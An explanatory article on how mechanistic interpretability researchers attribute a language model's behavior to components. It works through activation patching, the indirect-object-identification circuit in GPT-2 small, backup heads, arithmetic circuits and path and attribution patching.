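# One clean mechanism or many partial ones: how interpretability researchers credit model components for a behavior

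## The question, the basic tools and a worked example

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers pick a behavior, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and look for the parts of the network that produce it. Most recent work concerns transformers, the kind of network used in today's language models.

Sometimes the search turns up a part whose function can be described in one sentence. For example, GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, contains a part that finds a person's name earlier in the text and copies it into the prediction of the next word. Usually other parts matter too. Some add a little to the right answer. Some help only on certain prompts, or only while another part is working. Others contribute almost nothing until a researcher removes the main part, and then they perform its function.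 Researchers eventually have to decide whether to credit the behavior to one part or to a few dozen parts working together, which are different claims about the model.

The difference matters for AI audits, which *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists among the uses of such claims, since an auditor may want to know whether a hidden mechanism lies behind harmless-looking behavior. If the auditor removes a suspect part and sees no change, that doesn't show the part was inactive, because another part may have compensated for its removal.

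A *component* is any part of a model whose output a researcher can replace on its own. A *clean component* has one describable function and performs it reliably in the behavior under study. A *partial contributor* also affects the behavior, but its effect is small, dependent on context, mixed with other functions or hard to describe.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token's position the model maintains a long list of numbers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The stream starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original encoding and every layer's output so far. The stream carries information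 between layers but does no processing itself, so whatever layer 3 writes stays available to layer 9 unless a layer in between deletes it.

Each layer contains attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head at the end of a sentence can read the stream at an earlier name and write the result into the stream at the end. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. MLP blocks work on one position at a time and transform what the stream holds there. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities.

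Since the stream is a sum, what a component added to it shows part of that component's effect on the answer. The rest comes through later components, which read what earlier ones wrote, so a change to one output changes others further on. A head in layer 7 can matter a great deal while adding almost nothing to the answer itself, if heads in layer 9 depend on it.

It is also unclear whether heads are the right units to credit. Engineers chose to build transformers out of heads and blocks, but the learned computation may not divide along the same lines. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a small four-layer language model into learned pieces, requiring that only a small fraction of the pieces be needed to account for the model's behavior on any one input. The pieces in attention layers typically spanned several heads. *When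 Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* explains that a head that looks unreadable may have several jobs, may be one fragment of a circuit that runs across many heads, or may be a sign that the analyst divided the model in the wrong places. The researchers trained transformers on sequences for which they could derive the correct computation beforehand. Individual heads sometimes looked meaningless even though the heads together did exactly what the theory predicted. A finding that a behavior is distributed across many components can therefore reflect the choice of units as well as the model. Heads and MLP blocks are still the most common units in circuit studies, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) observe in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

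### Measuring an effect

To judge how much a component matters, researchers need to measure the behavior, usually with the *logit difference*, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure because components add to the residual stream, so a component can easily change the logit difference by a fixed amount. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise that token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Taking the difference also cancels anything that raises both scores equally, such as components that only predict that some name comes next. However, damage to the model can lower the wrong answer's score and so raise the logit difference, which looks like an improvement.

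After measuring the behavior, the researcher changes the outputs of components in the model. *Ablation* replaces a component's output with zero, an average or a value from another prompt to remove the information it carries. *Patching* replaces the output with the same component's output on another prompt. The two are the same operation when an ablation uses a value from another prompt.

Patching uses two matched prompts: the *original prompt*, which produces the behavior, and the *contrast prompt*, which does not. (Papers usually call them "clean" and "corrupted".) The researcher runs the model on the contrast prompt and saves the component's output. The researcher then runs the model on the original prompt, replaces the component's output with the saved one, lets everything after it compute as usual and measures the logit difference. The swap also works in reverse, with an output from the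 original prompt inserted into a run on the contrast prompt.

The contrast prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in outputs from "The Louvre is in" picks out the components that handle the landmark, while using an Italian version of the sentence picks out those that represent the language of the prompt. A component that responds the same way to the original and contrast prompts will not show up, even if the model relies on it to produce the answer.

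A *circuit* is a set of components, or of connections between them, that researchers propose as the explanation of a behavior. They typically test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behavior persists.

### Indirect object identification

The standard test case is a small grammatical task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the natural wrong answer is "John", the subject. They named the task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects.

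GPT-2 small is good at this. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of 3.56 means the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The right name's probability averaged 49%, with the rest spread across all other words.

Wang and colleagues made contrast prompts by filling the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats, so there is no single right answer. They ablated each head by replacing its output with its average over these prompts, because replacing it with zeros gave noisy results. Averaging over the IOI prompts would not have worked, because each of them repeats a name and the average would preserve that information.

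A simple way to solve the task is to find the names in the sentence, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits with a technique called path patching and found a circuit that roughly follows this procedure. The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads (12 layers of 12), grouped into seven classes. A label such as 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, both numbered from zero.

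| Class | Heads | Role on the "Mary and John" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads (2) | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads (3) | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal that the name repeats |
| Induction heads (4) | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send the same signal by another route, using what the previous token heads wrote |
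| S-inhibition heads (4) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the prompt, steer the name movers' attention away from "John" (S is for subject) |
| Name movers (3) | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers (2) | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to the same name and push its score down |
| Backup name movers (8) | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Do little until the name movers are gone, then take over the copying |

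The three name movers are the obvious candidates for clean components, but the other heads are harder to classify. The negative name movers appear to work against the correct answer, and Wang and colleagues guessed that they help the model hedge. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text and found a general rule that explains its behavior on IOI. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, it lowers the score of a second "love". This rule accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect, and the suppression makes the model's confidence better calibrated overall. Head 10.7 looks like a fault on IOI alone, but it may be one of the cleaner components described so far when judged across the whole range of text.

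The backup class is loosely defined. Wang and colleagues included heads whose effect on the logit difference exceeded 2% after the name movers were removed, a threshold they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight heads closely resemble name movers, and one of the others mostly copies the wrong name.

The table does not include the MLP blocks. Ablating the first one reverses the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any single later block does little, but ablating all the later ones together drives the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model now gives "John" the higher logit. Wang and colleagues left the role of these blocks for future work.

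IOI has nevertheless become the field's reference case. Miller and colleagues call its circuit the most studied in any language model. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) consider it the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic model, because researchers worked it out by hand and ablated whole groups of heads, whereas most later studies rank heads one at a time. They add that researchers established the tidy division into classes for this circuit and cannot assume it holds in others.

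The answer does not carry over even to closely similar models. He and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random training seed. All six are almost equally accurate on IOI, getting it right between 98.9% and 99.8% of the time. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of heads for which replacing their outputs with those from another prompt reliably makes the model switch to that prompt's answer. GPT-2 small needs three heads, while each of the other models needs two.

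Knowing which heads in GPT-2 small contribute to a behavior doesn't settle how much credit each one deserves. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured name mover 9.9 by patching in both directions. Restoring it alone in a run on the contrast prompt raises the logit difference by 2.575, while replacing it alone in a run on the original prompt lowers it by only 0.294. Both measurements are correct and use the same head and prompts, yet the first is almost nine times the second.

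Groups of heads cause a similar problem. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) ablated heads on one sentence template. Ablating the name movers reduced the logit difference by 0.463, and ablating the backups reduced it by 0.350. These effects sum to 0.813, but ablating all eleven heads together reduced the logit difference by 1.869. More than half of the joint loss therefore can't be attributed to either group alone.

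### Four components and a score of 10

A small invented system makes the problem easier to see. It has four components, A, B, C and D, and each is either on (1) or off (0). "On" means that the component has the output it would have on the original prompt, and "off" means that it has its output from the contrast prompt. The score plays the part of the logit difference:

score = 6a + 4b(1 − a) + 2ad + 2c

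The small letters are the on-off values of the components. Taking the terms in order:

- A adds 6 points whenever it is on. It is the clean component, the counterpart of a name mover.
- B adds 4 points, but only when A is off, because the factor (1 − a) is zero otherwise. B is A's backup.
- D adds 2 points, but only when A is on. It has no way to affect the score except through A, rather as the S-inhibition heads do much of their work by directing the name movers' attention.
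- C adds 2 points whatever the others are doing. It is an independent helper.

With everything off the score is 0. With everything on it is 6 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 10.

Earlier work describes similar patterns. Wang and colleagues considered a hypothetical model with two identical circuits, either of which could do the task. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such arrangements as logic gates. A backup behaves like an OR gate, where one working input is enough, and a dependent pair behaves like an AND gate, where both inputs are needed. The example combines an imperfect OR (A with B) and an AND (A with D). B replaces two-thirds of what A supplies, close to the roughly 70% compensation that Heimersheim and Nanda quote for real models. The example has no equivalent of a negative name mover.

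Each of the four components in this network can be switched on or off, which gives 16 combinations, and we can list the score for every one. Any remaining disagreement about the components therefore cannot come from missing data. In GPT-2 small, the 144 attention heads allow about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations, so researchers can test only a tiny fraction of them.

Of the 10 points, 2 clearly belong to C, but how much of the rest belongs to A is debatable. B contributes nothing while A is on, but it would restore 4 points if A were turned off, and it is unclear whether that should reduce A's credit. The term 2ad adds 2 points only when A and D are both on, so those points could be credited to either component or split between them. Standard methods handle these two cases differently, so even when applied correctly to this fully known system, they will give A a credit of 4, 5, 6 or 8.

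## What makes a component clean

In the invented system, the formula makes A the clean component. In a trained model, researchers have to establish this by experiment, and "clean" can refer to four properties. A component may have a function that can be described in one sentence. It may be reliable, performing that function on nearly every prompt where it applies. It may be specific, mattering much less for other tasks than for the one under study. And it may account for a large share of the effect. The first two properties are enough to make a component clean, but the stronger claim that it "does" the behavior usually assumes all four.

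Each property can occur without the others. In the invented system, C adds 2 points in every combination of the other components, whereas A adds 2, 4, 6 or 8 depending on whether B and D are on. C is therefore more reliable than A, although A usually adds more. The first MLP block in GPT-2 small has a large effect on IOI, but researchers have not described its function.

Head 10.7 in the same model has a describable function, copy suppression. It mostly does this one thing, but it does it on all sorts of text, so it isn't specific to a task. "Specific" can mean that a component has a single function or that it serves a single task, and these need separate evidence.

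A component with a general function can also look specialized if researchers test it on too few kinds of prompt. Some heads help a model give a fact it learned in training when the prompt contradicts that fact. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a reproducibility study, re-examined three earlier papers on this conflict and concluded that such heads work by suppressing copying in general. Because these prompts contain the false answer, a head that suppresses copying looks like one that favors the truth.

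### The argument for crediting one component

The claim that one component does a behavior rests on four premises:

1. The component performs a function that would produce the behavior.
2. It performs that function on the prompts in question.
3. The model's output depends on it.
4. No other component does comparable work.

Each premise needs a different kind of test, and the name movers in the IOI circuit show how the tests fit together.

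Researchers can test what a component can do without running it on the task. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at the position of a name, just after the first MLP block, and calculated what a head would write if it attended only to that name. They then converted the result into token scores and checked whether the name was in the top five. Over 1,000 samples, each of the three name movers passed more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This "copy score" is good evidence that the heads copy names, but the calculation assumes perfect attention, so it can't show which name a head copies in a real sentence.

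Researchers have to observe a head on the task's own prompts to learn what it attends to there. On IOI sentences, the name movers give the correct name 0.59 of their attention on average, so "attends to Mary" describes a strong tendency and not a fixed rule. The more they attend to a name, the more their output favors it, with a correlation above 0.81.

A head could do all this without affecting the answer, for instance if a later component erased what it wrote. Testing whether the answer depends on the head therefore requires an intervention, such as ablation or patching. When Wang and colleagues replaced only what the name movers contribute directly to the logits, the logit difference fell sharply. The same intervention on the two negative name movers raised it. These heads score 98% on a reversed version of the copy test, and their function is as easy to describe as that of the name movers,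 but it works against the behavior.

The premise that nothing else does comparable work is the hardest to test, because it concerns every other component in the model. Besides ablating the component alone, researchers have to measure the others and ablate it together with its possible substitutes. The name movers fail this test because there are three of them, and backup heads take over part of the copying when they are removed. They also copy whatever name they attend to, so they depend on the S-inhibition heads to steer them away from "John". Researchers can fairly say that head 9.9 copies names and that IOI depends on it, but not that it performs IOI on its own.

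### A readable head and a combination of rules

A component can perform its function reliably even when the output doesn't depend on it. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a passage and a question whose answer appears in the passage. To make sure the models took the answer from the passage instead of recalling it, the researchers changed the answer in the text, for example by placing the Space Needle in New York. Replacing the direct contributions of about ten attention heads with values from a contrast prompt was enough to push the average probability of the answer below 5%.

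One of those heads attends almost entirely to the answer in the passage. Others also attend to the answer but spread their attention over many other words, and some attend to the wrong place. The researchers used the single focused head to show users where an answer came from, and this head located the source better than several alternatives, including asking the model to cite its source. The method became less accurate when a question required combining several facts. For Vicuna-7B, the method's F1 score, a standard accuracy measure, fell from 0.57 with one step of reasoning to 0.36 with five.

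One head is therefore enough to locate the answer, but about ten contribute substantially to producing it. Basu and colleagues also replaced the answer in the prompt with a dash, so the models had to answer from memory. The focused head still attended strongly to the dash, but the answer now came through other components. Reaching a high patching score took more than 30 heads, and MLP blocks mattered more than before. An auditor who looked only at the focused head's attention would conclude that the model was still using the passage.

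Several mechanisms contribute to pronoun choice to a comparable degree. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses short texts that refer to a technician as "they", mention a customer as "she", and then require a pronoun for the technician. A model that tracks which pronoun goes with which person will answer "they". One that repeats the latest pronoun will answer "she", and one that follows occupational stereotypes will answer "he".

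For each of these rules, the researchers looked for directions in the residual stream that carry the relevant information. They tested candidate directions by swapping the stream's values along them between two prompts and checking whether the pronoun changed as the rule predicts. They found usable directions for all three rules, although those for tracking and stereotype overlapped. They then fitted a formula that combines the three rules' predictions and compared its results with the pronoun probabilities of ten models. The formula scored between 0.915 and 0.995 on a similarity scale where 1 means an exact match.

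Trinley and colleagues describe this as accounting for 91–99.5% of the models' behavior, which overstates the case for a combination. In every model, the best single rule scores within 0.05 of the full combination. In OLMo-2 13B, tracking alone scores slightly higher than the combination, at 0.959 against 0.953. Removing the recency and stereotype rules together usually lowers the score most, so there is good evidence that models do more than track pronouns, but weaker evidence that they need all three rules.

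These rules also differ in how many heads carry them out. In OLMo-2 1B, ablating 11 heads that copy a person together with their pronoun cut accuracy from 94% to 16%, while ablating 11 random heads lowered it by only 7 percentage points. The heads that repeat the latest pronoun were harder to isolate in that model, and ablating 72 of them cut accuracy from 80% to 44%. In Qwen2.5 7B, ablating one such head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. Each test used only 50 examples, but the differences are large. Within one behavior, a mechanism that uses a few heads can compete with one that uses dozens, and the balance varies between models.

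### Arithmetic as many rules or one algorithm

Researchers mostly agree on what the parts are in the cases so far, but they disagree in arithmetic. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier work into a camp that finds models run an algorithm and a camp that finds a collection of shortcuts.

The main evidence for shortcuts comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024). In the language model Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers to the final position, and MLP blocks from layer 16 onward produce the answer there. Each of those blocks is made up of individual units called neurons, and about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to get the right answer.

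Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. On "226 − 68 =", one neuron fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number, or to results with a certain remainder. No single neuron identifies 158, but together they raise its score the most. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the top neurons for each operation to at least one pattern. The standard was fairly loose, since a neuron counted if the prompts that most activated it overlapped with the pattern by more than 60%.

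These neurons have describable functions but account for small shares of the effect. The researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time and tested the model on prompts that fit the pattern. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Some neurons were not very reliable, failing to respond to prompts that fit their pattern even when switched on. Each prompt also fits several patterns, and the remaining neurons continued to support the right answer.

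Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models of similar size use one algorithm. They found that the residual stream represents a number roughly as a point on a helix. One part of the representation grows steadily with the number, while others circle with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10, for example, tracks the last digit. To add two numbers, the model combines their helices into a helix for the sum, much as turning a clock hand adds hours, and then converts that helix into an answer. In GPT-J, the MLP blocks in layers 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19–27 turn it into a prediction.

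As a test, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to the most influential 1% of GPT-J's neurons with values calculated from the helix formula. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values. However, they could not isolate the step in which the model combines the two helices, and they accept that their algorithm may be one of several methods the model uses at once. They have better evidence for how the model represents numbers than for how it adds them.

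The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to the circle with period 10 will fire for all sums with the same last digit. Researchers can describe it alone as implementing a shortcut about last digits, or together with the others as one of many neurons that read a shared representation. The disagreement is partly about whether to describe the neurons or the information they read.

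Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, grouped the neurons differently, by whether they handle the units, tens or hundreds digit. They ran "347 + 231" but gave the units group the activations it has on "261 + 512". If the group handles only the last digit, the answer should change from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of addition problems for the units group, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates in the larger Llama 3 70B were about half as high. None of the problems involved carrying, which would have linked the digits. The groups are simple to describe, but they contain about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer, compared with 1.5% for the set that Nikankin and colleagues found sufficient.

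In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) later tested whether the arithmetic neurons are reliable across different kinds of prompt. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and found a set that all three formats shared. The overlap was greatest among the top 50–100 neurons per layer, and neurons further down the ranking were more specific to one format.

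Sometimes a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of these errors in addition and subtraction. Naganna and colleagues infer that the formats use one circuit in different states. But these neurons act late in the model, where the answer can already be read from the residual stream, so the copied activations may have transferred the answer without repairing the calculation.

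### Consistency and specificity across tasks

Researchers who study one behavior at a time rarely check whether the components they find matter for other behaviors. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colors of objects, and two sets of school science questions.

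For each task, the researchers took 1,000 examples and found a circuit for each one, consisting of the 10% of components with the highest scores. The scores came from two fast approximations to patching, called EAP-IG and RelP. The circuit for the whole task contained every component that appeared in at least half of the individual circuits. They did this twice, first with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and then with individual MLP neurons.

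They measured consistency as the fraction of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers. For specificity, they ablated a task's own circuit, measured the loss of accuracy on 200 new examples, and subtracted the average loss on the same task from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. A gap near zero means that ablating a task's own circuit reduces accuracy about as much as ablating another task's circuit does on average.

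| Components | Scoring method | Median consistency | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were stable from one example to the next, but ablating one task's circuit hurt an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit did. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred across examples. For most tasks, both kinds of circuit passed the usual test of dependence, in which ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and makeup. However, a circuit that every task depends on can also pass this test.

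There were exceptions. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI did not change accuracy on IOI. Ablating the heads and blocks that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's removed 95% of accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks. This result used stricter circuits, which included only components that appeared in every example. For the remaining tasks, ablating the components exclusive to a task's circuit reduced accuracy on other tasks at least as much as on its own.

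MLP blocks account for much of the overlap. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. A block contains thousands of neurons, so it can rank near the top on every example even if different neurons inside it matter each time. The low consistency of neurons also fits the bag of heuristics, in which different sums activate different shortcuts. Naganna and colleagues could still find a stable set of arithmetic neurons because they averaged each neuron's importance over many prompts before ranking it. Averaging hides variation between examples, which Li and Subramani could see because they ranked neurons on each example separately.

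Li and Subramani also tried learned features, patterns of activity that a second network extracts from the model. In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, so changing the unit again did not produce circuits that were both consistent and specific. Whether a mechanism looks single therefore depends partly on the unit researchers choose. Addition can appear to be done by a few MLP blocks that other tasks also use, by three groups of neurons that each handle a digit, or by thousands of neurons with small and partly overlapping roles.

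## Direct effect: path patching and its faster approximations

The simplest way to credit a component, such as an attention head, is to measure its *direct effect* on a chosen target, which can be the logits or another component's input. This is the effect that remains when researchers hold fixed the components between the two.

Patching a whole component measures more than its direct effect, because the change also alters the output of later components. A large effect shows that the answer depends on a head, but not whether the head writes the answer or only influences another head that does.

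### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* to separate these cases. It replaces a component's output only along chosen paths, from a sender (an attention head) to a receiver (the target):

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the contrast prompt, and save every component's output.
2. Run the original prompt again. Give the sender its output from the contrast prompt, and hold every other head at its saved output from the original prompt. Let the MLP blocks and normalization steps recompute.
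3. Save the value that the receiver would have in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver to its saved value. Let everything after it compute as usual.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of an ordinary run.

Because step 2 freezes the other heads, the sender's change can't reach the receiver through them. It can still pass through MLP blocks, so "direct" in this method means "not through another attention head". If the receiver is the residual stream after the last layer, the procedure measures the sender's direct effect on the logits.

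The receiver can also be the *query*, *key* or *value* input of an attention head. The head compares a query from the position it writes to with a key from each position it can read, and the match determines how much attention each position gets. It then copies information, the values, from those positions. A sender can therefore change where the head attends by changing the head's query or keys, or what it copies by changing the head's values.

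### Tracing the IOI circuit backward

Wang and colleagues began with the logits as the receiver and tried every head at the end of the prompt as the sender, averaging over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Only a few heads in the last layers had large effects: the name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), which raise the logit difference, and the negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10), which lower it.

The researchers next looked for what the name movers depend on. Their values seemed to need no explanation, since these heads copy whatever they attend to. Their keys at "Mary" probably hold little about the task, because "Mary" appears before any name has repeated. The researchers therefore used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. Replacing all four along this path shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" toward the first "John". None of the four had stood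 out in the search for direct effects on the logits.

To learn what the S-inhibition heads write, the researchers went back to patching whole outputs. Path patching ignores the way heads within a later class respond to one another, and here they wanted to include it. They built prompts that changed the repeated name, its position or both, and copied the S-inhibition heads' outputs from these prompts into the original run. Reversing the position information alone took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while randomizing the name alone took it only to 2.45. A simple sum described all six combinations with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

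logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here position is 1 if correct and −1 if reversed, and name is 1 if correct, 0 if random and −1 if reversed. The S-inhibition heads thus mostly send the name movers information about which position to avoid, and less about which name.

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" but pass on the position of the first, so they must get that position from other heads. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values found two of the duplicate token heads (0.1 and 3.0) and two of the induction heads (5.5 and 6.9), which attend to the word after the first "John". A separate search through the S-inhibition heads' keys added 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention is less focused. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also appeared in that search, but their effects had the opposite sign, so whether a head helps or hurts can depend on the path. Path patching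 into the induction heads' keys found the previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

Wang and colleagues checked this account by altering the position information in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads. This produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that they got by altering the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the names but not their positions produced less than 8% of that drop. They did not study how the induction heads produce a position signal, which is not what these heads were known for.

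This kind of backward search can find only heads that affect a receiver already on the list, and only while the rest of the model is intact. The researchers found the backup name movers only after removing the name movers and repeating the first step.

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, recovered the circuit's main links without replacing any outputs. Their method works backward through one ordinary run, dividing each component's credit among the earlier components that wrote what it read. Starting from the name movers' queries, it found an S-inhibition head every time, with a median rank of 1 among earlier heads. It found the links into the S-inhibition heads' values and the induction heads' keys in at least 95% of cases. But the researchers had to know which of a head's three inputs to examine. When they combined all the paths, MLP blocks and early heads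 got large scores just because so many paths ran through them.

### Direct effects in the four-component system

In the invented system with everything on, A writes 8 points to the score (including the 2 that depend on D), C writes 2, and B and D write nothing. On the contrast prompt they all write 0. Replacing each output along its direct path to the score therefore gives these effects:

| Component | Direct effect on the score |
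|---|---|
| A | 8 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 2 |
| D | 0 |

The effects add up to 10, the whole score, because the output is the sum of what the components write. So A looks responsible for four-fifths of the behavior.

D affects the score but gets zero because the table counts its 2 points as part of A's 8. A researcher who follows the IOI procedure would find D at the next step by taking A as the receiver, since replacing D's output on that path lowers A's contribution from 8 to 6. B also gets zero, but it is harder to find because it sends nothing along its path to the score while A is on.

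Patching only the path from A to B reveals B. B then responds as though A were off and writes 4 points, while A still contributes its 8, so the score rises from 10 to 14. But a researcher searching backward would have no reason to try B as a receiver, since B has no direct effect on the score. The result also explains why patching A's whole output lowers the score by only 4, because the direct path loses 8 points and B restores 4.

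### Why the sum is inexact in a real model

Before a model converts the residual stream to logits, a normalization step rescales the whole stream to a standard size, so each component's contribution to the logits depends on the outputs of all the others. Suppose a component supplies 4 points of a logit difference of 10, and removing it shrinks the stream by 10%. The normalization then scales up the remaining 6 points to about 6.7, so the measured effect is 3.3 instead of 4.

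A common shortcut, *direct logit attribution*, converts each component's output directly into logits. Researchers can fix the scaling factor at its value in the ordinary run so that the contributions add up. Wang and colleagues left the scaling out when they plotted name movers' outputs against their attention. They reported that more careful approximations were complicated and gave similar results.

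Later MLP blocks are another source of error. Path patching lets them recompute, and they respond nonlinearly to changes in their input. If two heads feed the same block, changing both can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of changing each alone. Freezing the blocks as well would remove this problem, but it would also exclude any contribution the heads make through them.

Part of the logit difference may not come from any component. Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that a constant in GPT-2 small's final normalization favors "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit on every prompt, compared with a total logit difference of about 3. Averaging over pairs of prompts that swap the two names cancels this constant.

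### Testing a claim about paths

Wang and colleagues used path patching to search for a circuit. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) turned it into a test of claims about where a behavior is located. Such a claim lists the paths from input to output that matter on a given set of texts. The researcher feeds the original text into those paths and a different text into all the others. If the claim is right, the output should stay the same.

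Paths often share components, so the test has to separate them first. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to the stream:

output = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

The input x appears four times, once for each path: straight to the output, through f₀ only, through f₁ only, and through f₀ and then f₁. Because each path has its own copy of x, a researcher can change the input on one path and leave the others alone. A list of components doesn't show which paths matter, because f₀ lies on two of them and perhaps only one of those matters.

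To score a claim, the researcher measures how much the output still changes on average and compares this with the change under a baseline claim that the paths in question don't matter. If the output changes a quarter as much as under the baseline, the claim explains 75% of the baseline change. The score is negative if the output changes more than under the baseline.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried the test on induction heads in a small model with two layers of attention and no MLP blocks. Induction heads help a model continue repeated text. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", they help it predict "athan". In the standard account, a previous token head in the first layer records at each position which token came before. An induction head in the second layer then searches these records for the current token and copies the token that followed it last time.

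On 100,000 web texts, the claim that only these paths matter explained 28.2% of the two induction heads' effect on the model's prediction error. The researchers then added paths by which the induction heads read a token through first-layer heads attending to that token's own position, which raised the figure to 48.6%. Most of the gain came from the values and queries. The small gain from the keys suggested that the induction heads also use text from further back than the previous token.

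Induction heads have one of the clearest descriptions of any component, but the simple version of that description leaves most of their effect unexplained. The scoring is strict, however, because it counts every deviation on every text, in either direction. Comparing average performance with and without the change is less strict, because gains on some texts can cancel losses on others and make a poor claim look accurate. The strict score is also an average, so a claim can score well overall and still fail badly on a few texts.

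### Estimating effects from slopes

Path patching needs separate runs for every pair of sender and receiver. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections between the heads, MLP blocks, input and output of GPT-2 small. The number grows quickly with larger models and smaller units. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

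Nanda's *attribution patching* estimates all these effects together. The idea is to measure how steeply the logit difference rises or falls as a component's output starts to change, and to assume that the slope stays the same all the way to the contrast value:

estimated change = (z′ − z) · ∂m/∂z

Here z is the component's output on the original prompt, z′ is its output on the contrast prompt, and m is the logit difference. Outputs are lists of numbers, so the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A single backward pass, the calculation developers use to train models, gives the slope ∂m/∂z, or gradient, for every component. The whole procedure takes that pass and one run on each prompt. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head and position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

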